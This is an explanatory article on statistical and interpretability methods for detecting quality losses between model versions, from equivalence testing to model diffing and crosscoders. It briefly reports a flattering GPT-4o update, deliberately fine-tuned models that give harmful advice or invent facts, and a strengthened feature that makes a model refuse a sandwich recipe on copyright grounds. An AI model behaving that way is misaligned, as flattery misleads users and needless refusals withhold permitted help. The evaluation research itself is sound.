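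| Skipped layers, with corrections | −1.07 (−1.26 to −0.87) | – |
| Skipped layers, no corrections | −1.67 (−1.90 to −1.43) | – |

The judge detected both damaged versions and ranked them correctly, though the losses were 1.6 to 1.8 times as large as before. Kaplan attributes the increase to harder prompts and more random word choice. With a margin of 0.3 points, the first four rows count as equivalent. The strict rule on Llama also shows a statistically significant loss, which Kaplan could not explain. The two findings are compatible because a difference can be real and still smaller than the margin.

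Most of the uncertainty comes from variation in the models' answers rather than from the judge. When the judge rated the same Qwen answer twice, the random error in a single rating had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, while the difference in rating between two answers from the unmodified model had a standard deviation of 0.94. More prompts would therefore narrow the intervals much more than a better judge would. The ratings also agreed with objective checks where these existed. On the hard problems, Qwen's correct answers averaged 6.07 and its wrong ones 2.45.

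Results for particular kinds of prompt are less certain. Kaplan's summary describes 4-bit Qwen as statistically indistinguishable from the original, to within 0.3 points, in both English and Chinese. The English prose results establish equivalence at that margin, but Kaplan's test was inconclusive for Chinese because the interval around the estimated loss of 0.16 points extends to a loss of 0.42. Ratings on the arithmetic problems are even less informative because every answer from the original Qwen got a 7. BS.1534 includes a similar warning that a listening test may be invalid if most ratings fall in the top fifth of the scale.

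### When the new version is meant to differ

Kaplan designed the method for changes that are supposed to preserve quality. A new generation of a model is supposed to answer many questions differently, so a two-sample test would only confirm that its answers differ. An equivalence test would also fail a version that was 5 points better than its predecessor.

For such a release, a developer can skip one of the two one-sided tests and check only that each important quality has not fallen by more than its margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. With 17.66 per cent churn, a 2-point margin and no true change, 2,730 questions give an 80 per cent chance of passing, because only one test has to succeed. If the new version is truly 1 point better, about 1,200 questions give the same chance.

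Testing more qualities requires more questions for each one. If a developer tests 20 unchanged qualities and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of passing, all 20 will pass only about 1 per cent of the time. For all 20 to pass about 80 per cent of the time, each needs a 99 per cent chance, which takes about 7,000 questions per quality at the same churn. A developer with fewer questions must either accept wider margins or investigate many false alarms.

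Someone also has to choose the prompts and define what counts as worse. Kaplan's prompts cover explanatory prose, programming, arithmetic and hard problems, but not personal advice. The top rating is for an answer that is complete, correct and well formed. A model that had become as flattering as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 might therefore get the same ratings as its predecessor. OpenAI could compare that update with the earlier version of GPT-4o, but no test in its release process measured sycophancy.

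## Finding losses in qualities nobody has listed

An equivalence test can show that Welsh accuracy has stayed within its margin, but only if somebody thought to test Welsh. To find a loss nobody has thought of, evaluators can search for any difference between two versions and then have people judge whether it matters. Image-quality researchers developed a method of this kind well before large language models existed.

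### Making two metrics disagree

A photograph can go wrong in so many ways that no collection of test pictures could cover them all. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, therefore have a computer construct the pictures on which two quality metrics disagree most. The procedure has five steps:

1. Add random noise to an original picture.
2. Adjust the pixels to raise metric B as far as possible while keeping metric A's score constant.
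3. Start again from the noisy picture and lower metric B as far as possible, with metric A's score still constant.
4. Show people both results beside the original and ask which looks better.
5. Swap the two metrics and repeat.

If people easily see that one picture is better, metric A is wrong about that pair, because it gave both the same score.

Wang and Simoncelli illustrate this with two formulas for the contrast of a bright square on a darker background: the difference in brightness, and that difference divided by the background's brightness. Suppose the background is 20 and the square is 40, on a screen that ranges from 10 to 100. With the difference held at 20, the ratio is highest (2) for a background of 10 and a square of 30, and lowest (0.25) for a background of 80 and a square of 100. If viewers see much more contrast in the darker pair, the difference formula has failed.

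Their main experiment compared mean squared error (MSE), the pixel-by-pixel measure behind PSNR, with SSIM, which compares the local structure of two pictures. Ten photographs at ten noise levels gave 200 pairs, and five viewers, including one of the researchers, judged each pair twice. At low noise levels the viewers could only guess. At higher levels they could tell apart pictures with equal MSE much more easily than pictures with equal SSIM, so SSIM was the better metric. But in one example, two pictures had the same SSIM score although one had small patches of very noticeable damage.

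Nobody had to list those kinds of damage beforehand, but the search only covers changes that affect at least one metric's score. VMAF v0 does not measure colour, so if it were compared with another metric that doesn't either, the search would leave the colour unchanged and viewers would never see colour damage. Wang and Simoncelli also warn that the method can refute a metric but never prove one correct, and that the constructed pictures may look very unnatural.

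### Choosing the prompts on which models differ

Later researchers selected test cases from a large collection instead of constructing them. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) did this for image classifiers, picking the pictures that the classifiers disagreed on most. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to eight language models.

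The researchers generated 30,000 prompts in each of four areas: scientific knowledge, mathematics, writing and coding. For every pair of models, they used software to compare the meanings of the two answers to each prompt, and kept the ten prompts with the least similar answers. They also penalised prompts that resembled those already chosen, because without this penalty four of the ten writing prompts were about poetry. Eight models make 28 pairs, so each area needed only 280 comparisons, which 13 postgraduates judged.

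Feng and colleagues checked their mathematics ranking against an existing benchmark. For seven of the models, the ranking from the selected prompts matched the benchmark's, except that the bottom two were swapped. When they chose prompts at random instead, the benchmark's second-best model ranked fifth. Reading the selected answers also revealed faults that had not shown up in any score, such as GPT-4-Turbo's tendency toward laziness.

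Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, tested ten reward models. They collected answers to 1,000 prompts and, for each pair of reward models, kept the ten pairs of answers on which the two models disagreed most, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which answer in each pair was better. On a sample of 200 pairs, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5 per cent of the time. The resulting ranking of the reward models differed substantially from that of an established benchmark, RewardBench 2.

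The best reward model agreed with the judge on 91.6 per cent of its disputed pairs and the worst on 24.9 per cent. When two reward models prefer opposite answers, only one can agree with the judge, so the average has to be close to 50 per cent, and it is. These percentages therefore do not measure overall accuracy, and the worst model may still be right about most ordinary answers. Selecting extreme cases is an efficient way to find faults, but it does not show how common they are. It also misses any fault that both models share, because their answers will then be alike.

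### Inspecting the difference in codecs

Audio engineers can subtract a decoded recording from the original and listen to what is left. If they can make out the singer's words, the codec has changed part of the voice. Video engineers can do the same by displaying the difference between the original and decoded frames, usually brightened. The difference shows what changed but not whether anyone would notice, because noise that the music masked becomes audible once the music is gone. A harmless delay can also make the difference loud. If the codec delays the sound by a tenth of a millisecond, a 5-kilohertz tone is inverted relative to the original, so subtraction doubles it instead of cancelling it.

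A safer approach is to ask listeners whether they hear any difference at all. *A Curious Case of the Missing Measure* describes such a test of two neural systems for reconstructing sound, DAC and BigVGAN v2. Three listeners, two of them authors of the study, heard 150 one-second sounds processed by each system. In one version of the test, each trial had three clips, two of them identical, and the listener had to pick the odd one out. Someone who hears no difference will be right a third of the time, so the researchers corrected for guessing:

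true detection rate = (3 × observed rate − 1)/2.

If listeners pick the right clip half the time, for example, correcting for lucky guesses means they detect the difference in 25 per cent of trials. After this correction, 85 per cent of BigVGAN's clips and 59 per cent of DAC's were indistinguishable from the originals. Three automatic measures did no better than chance at predicting which clips people could tell apart. The researchers listened to the clips and found thin harmonics, wavering pitch, blurred attacks, and background hiss that the systems had added or removed. The percentages are rough because there were only three listeners, but the list of faults is still useful.

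### Describing how two models' answers differ

Nobody can subtract one written answer from another, so a person or another model has to describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They gave the two models they were comparing 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, and a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a claim, such as "uses more tables". An AI judge then checked every claim on 500 new prompts.

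The next table lists some of the claims. "Frequency" is the share of new prompts on which the judge detected the behaviour, and "accuracy" is the share of those prompts on which the behaviour was stronger in the predicted model. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

| Model | Claim | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuned on risky financial advice | Gives harmful or unethical advice | 3.4% | 100% |
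| Same | Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Same | Often invents facts | 39.1% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, preview version | Uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Same | Uses clear headings and sections | 87.4% | 70.0% |

Accuracy averaged above 87 per cent for models that researchers had deliberately altered. It averaged 63 per cent for the two Gemini versions, which are closer to an ordinary update. An alternative method, which looks for features inside a separate "reader" model that respond more to one version's answers, reached 72 per cent. Many of the proposed differences between the Gemini versions were therefore weak tendencies. But some were real. For example, a direct count showed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

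Researchers altered a Gemma model so that it would assume the user is a woman, and both methods missed the change. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal it, and even on those the altered model made the assumption in fewer than 7 per cent of its answers, no more often than the original did. Asking what to wear to a wedding exposes the assumption, but a tester has to think of that question. More varied prompts help. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 queries that force a choice between two principles, and found distinct priorities in models from four companies.

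A language model asked to find differences will usually report some, whether or not they are real. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes claims from one set of answers and tests them on another. It also limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false. For 100 claims and a 5 per cent limit, an evaluator calculates the probability that chance alone would produce evidence at least as strong for each claim, and sorts the claims from the lowest probability to the highest. The evaluator then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th probability is at most 0.05 × *k*/100, and accepts the first *k* claims. If *k* is 20, the evaluator can expect about one of the accepted claims to be false.

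Even a statistically significant difference may be unimportant. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) examines how training changes whom a model believes when it checks facts. Training changed the model's reaction to a favourite-colour emoji in someone's profile by as much as its reaction to the person's job. Without the emoji as a control, the researchers might have reported a new bias based on jobs.

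Some changes are too rare to appear in a thousand answers. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* exaggerates them, much as an engineer turns up the volume of a difference signal. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. The method replaces the new version's logits with

new + α(new − old),

where α sets the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose training has raised the probability of a dangerous continuation from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. If there is only one alternative and α is 2, the amplified probability is about 9 per cent, so a few dozen attempts will probably reveal it. But the same formula exaggerates harmless changes, and evaluators still have to find out how often the behaviour occurs without amplification.

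### Comparing internal features

Anyone with access to both models' parameters can also compare their internal activity. A tool called a crosscoder learns a shared set of features that can reconstruct this activity in both models. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept, and each feature has a separate vector for each model. If a feature's vector for the old model is close to zero, the feature appears to be new.

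Features that appear exclusive to a newer model often are not. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares a small Gemma model with its later chat version. The original method labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but a direct check found that the older model also represented most of them. The method penalised large vectors during training, which could shrink a feature's vector for the older model to zero even when that model used the concept. A revised method largely avoided this and found features for false statements by the user and for several kinds of refusal. But adding all its features to the older model's activity closed only 59 per cent of the gap between the two models' outputs over full answers, so the features could still miss many changes.

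Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different developers and found that most features exclusive to one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. One of the exceptions, which surprised them, controlled how OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The results also varied between runs, with a feature for American exceptionalism appearing in only two of the three crosscoders they trained on the same two models.

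Newer versions are better at finding planted changes. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reliably isolated the features responsible for trained-in behaviour across ten test models, though methods that don't use such features did equally well. Planted changes are an easier test than a real update, because the researchers know what they should find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

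### Private and rotating tests

Developers can also reserve a test for the end of development, so that they neither train on its questions nor use its results to choose between versions. A private test on the same subjects as the public ones catches a model that has learned the public questions instead of the skill. To catch other losses, it has to cover qualities the public tests leave out, preferably chosen by people who did not set the training goals.

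A private test loses its value if developers keep using it to make choices. Suppose 50 candidates are equally good and any two of them differ in correctness on 12 per cent of the test's 1,000 questions. The top scorer will typically be about 1.7 percentage points above the average by luck alone, and that advantage will disappear on new questions. Developers who see the results will also start to fix whatever lowers their scores, and may put less effort into qualities the test leaves out. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that repeated testing on fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of improvement.

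Rotating tests slow this down by replacing the questions, or better still the subjects, at every release. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of regularly changing the proxy. New questions are expensive to write. They may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so evaluators have to run both the old and the new model on each new set. Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from checking it for wrong answers.

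### Expert use and user reports

Experts who use a model freely can notice flaws that nobody would have thought to test for. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who was working on Pi, a coding tool. Newer Claude models, including Opus 4.8, sometimes added invented fields when they called Pi's editing function, which older models did not do. The edit itself was usually correct, but Pi rejected the call and prompted the model to retry. A benchmark that checks only the finished code would probably record a success.

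Expert time is expensive, and a small group can test only a few conversations. If 20 testers each hold 50 conversations, they have a 37 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand. Testers who do encounter the fault may not recognise it, or may be unable to say what is wrong, like those who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. It helps to have testers compare unlabelled answers from both versions and save examples, so that others can rerun the prompts.

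Users cover a far wider range of cases, at no cost to the developer, but by the time they complain the loss has already affected them. Their reports are also noisy, since bad luck alone can produce complaints, as in the earlier example of people who ask a tool 20 questions a week. A developer can allow for this by running an A/B test and comparing how many users of each version complain. This comparison can be sensitive to small losses. If the share of bad answers in that example rose from 10 to 12 per cent, the share of people who get five or more in a week would nearly double, from 4.3 to 8.3 per cent. The comparison still misses faults that users cannot recognise or happen to like, such as flattery.

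### An example: a better coding model

Suppose an update raises a model's coding score from 60 to 66, and the developer tests nothing else. The update also makes the model's stories more alike and lowers its accuracy in Welsh from 70 to 60 per cent. On factual questions, its average stated confidence rises from 80 to 90 per cent, while its accuracy stays at 75 per cent.

The developer first uses a language model to describe how the old and new versions' answers differ on 1,000 ordinary prompts. According to these descriptions, the new version sounds more certain. That would be an improvement if the old version had been too hesitant, so the developer also tests both versions on questions with known answers. The gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 5 to 15 points, which shows that the change is a loss.

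The description probably misses the other two losses. If one prompt in a thousand is in Welsh, the sample has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and one or two examples would be too few to form a group. Each new story may look fine beside the old version's, because the sameness appears only when someone reads many answers to the same prompt.

The developer then selects the prompts whose old and new answers are least similar from a pool of 30,000, about 30 of which are in Welsh. Some of the Welsh prompts will be selected if the new version misunderstands the question, but not if it only makes grammatical mistakes, which hardly change the meaning. Story prompts will be selected whatever the update did, because even two runs of the same model produce different stories. To correct for this, the developer can subtract the typical difference between two runs of the old version on the same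 prompt.

People are more likely to find these two losses. A Welsh speaker would notice the mistakes quickly, and a fiction editor would notice the repetition after a dozen stories, but the developer has to think of recruiting them. A rotating test that covers five of 50 languages at each release could take up to ten releases to reach Welsh.

| Loss | Likely first sign | Test to confirm it | What could still escape |
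|---|---|---|---|
| Stories more alike | An editor reads many answers to one prompt | Variety among repeated answers from each version | Sameness in a genre that no tester reads |
| Overconfidence | An AI description of the differences | Confidence and accuracy on questions with known answers | Overconfidence in long-range forecasts, which nobody can check yet |
| Worse Welsh | A Welsh-speaking tester or user | The same Welsh questions for both versions | Errors in specialised Welsh, such as tenancy law |

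Slow declines can also go unnoticed. If Welsh accuracy falls by 1 point at each release, every release may pass a test that allows a 2-point drop from the previous one, but after ten releases the model will be 10 points worse. The developer can catch this by also comparing each release with one fixed older version.
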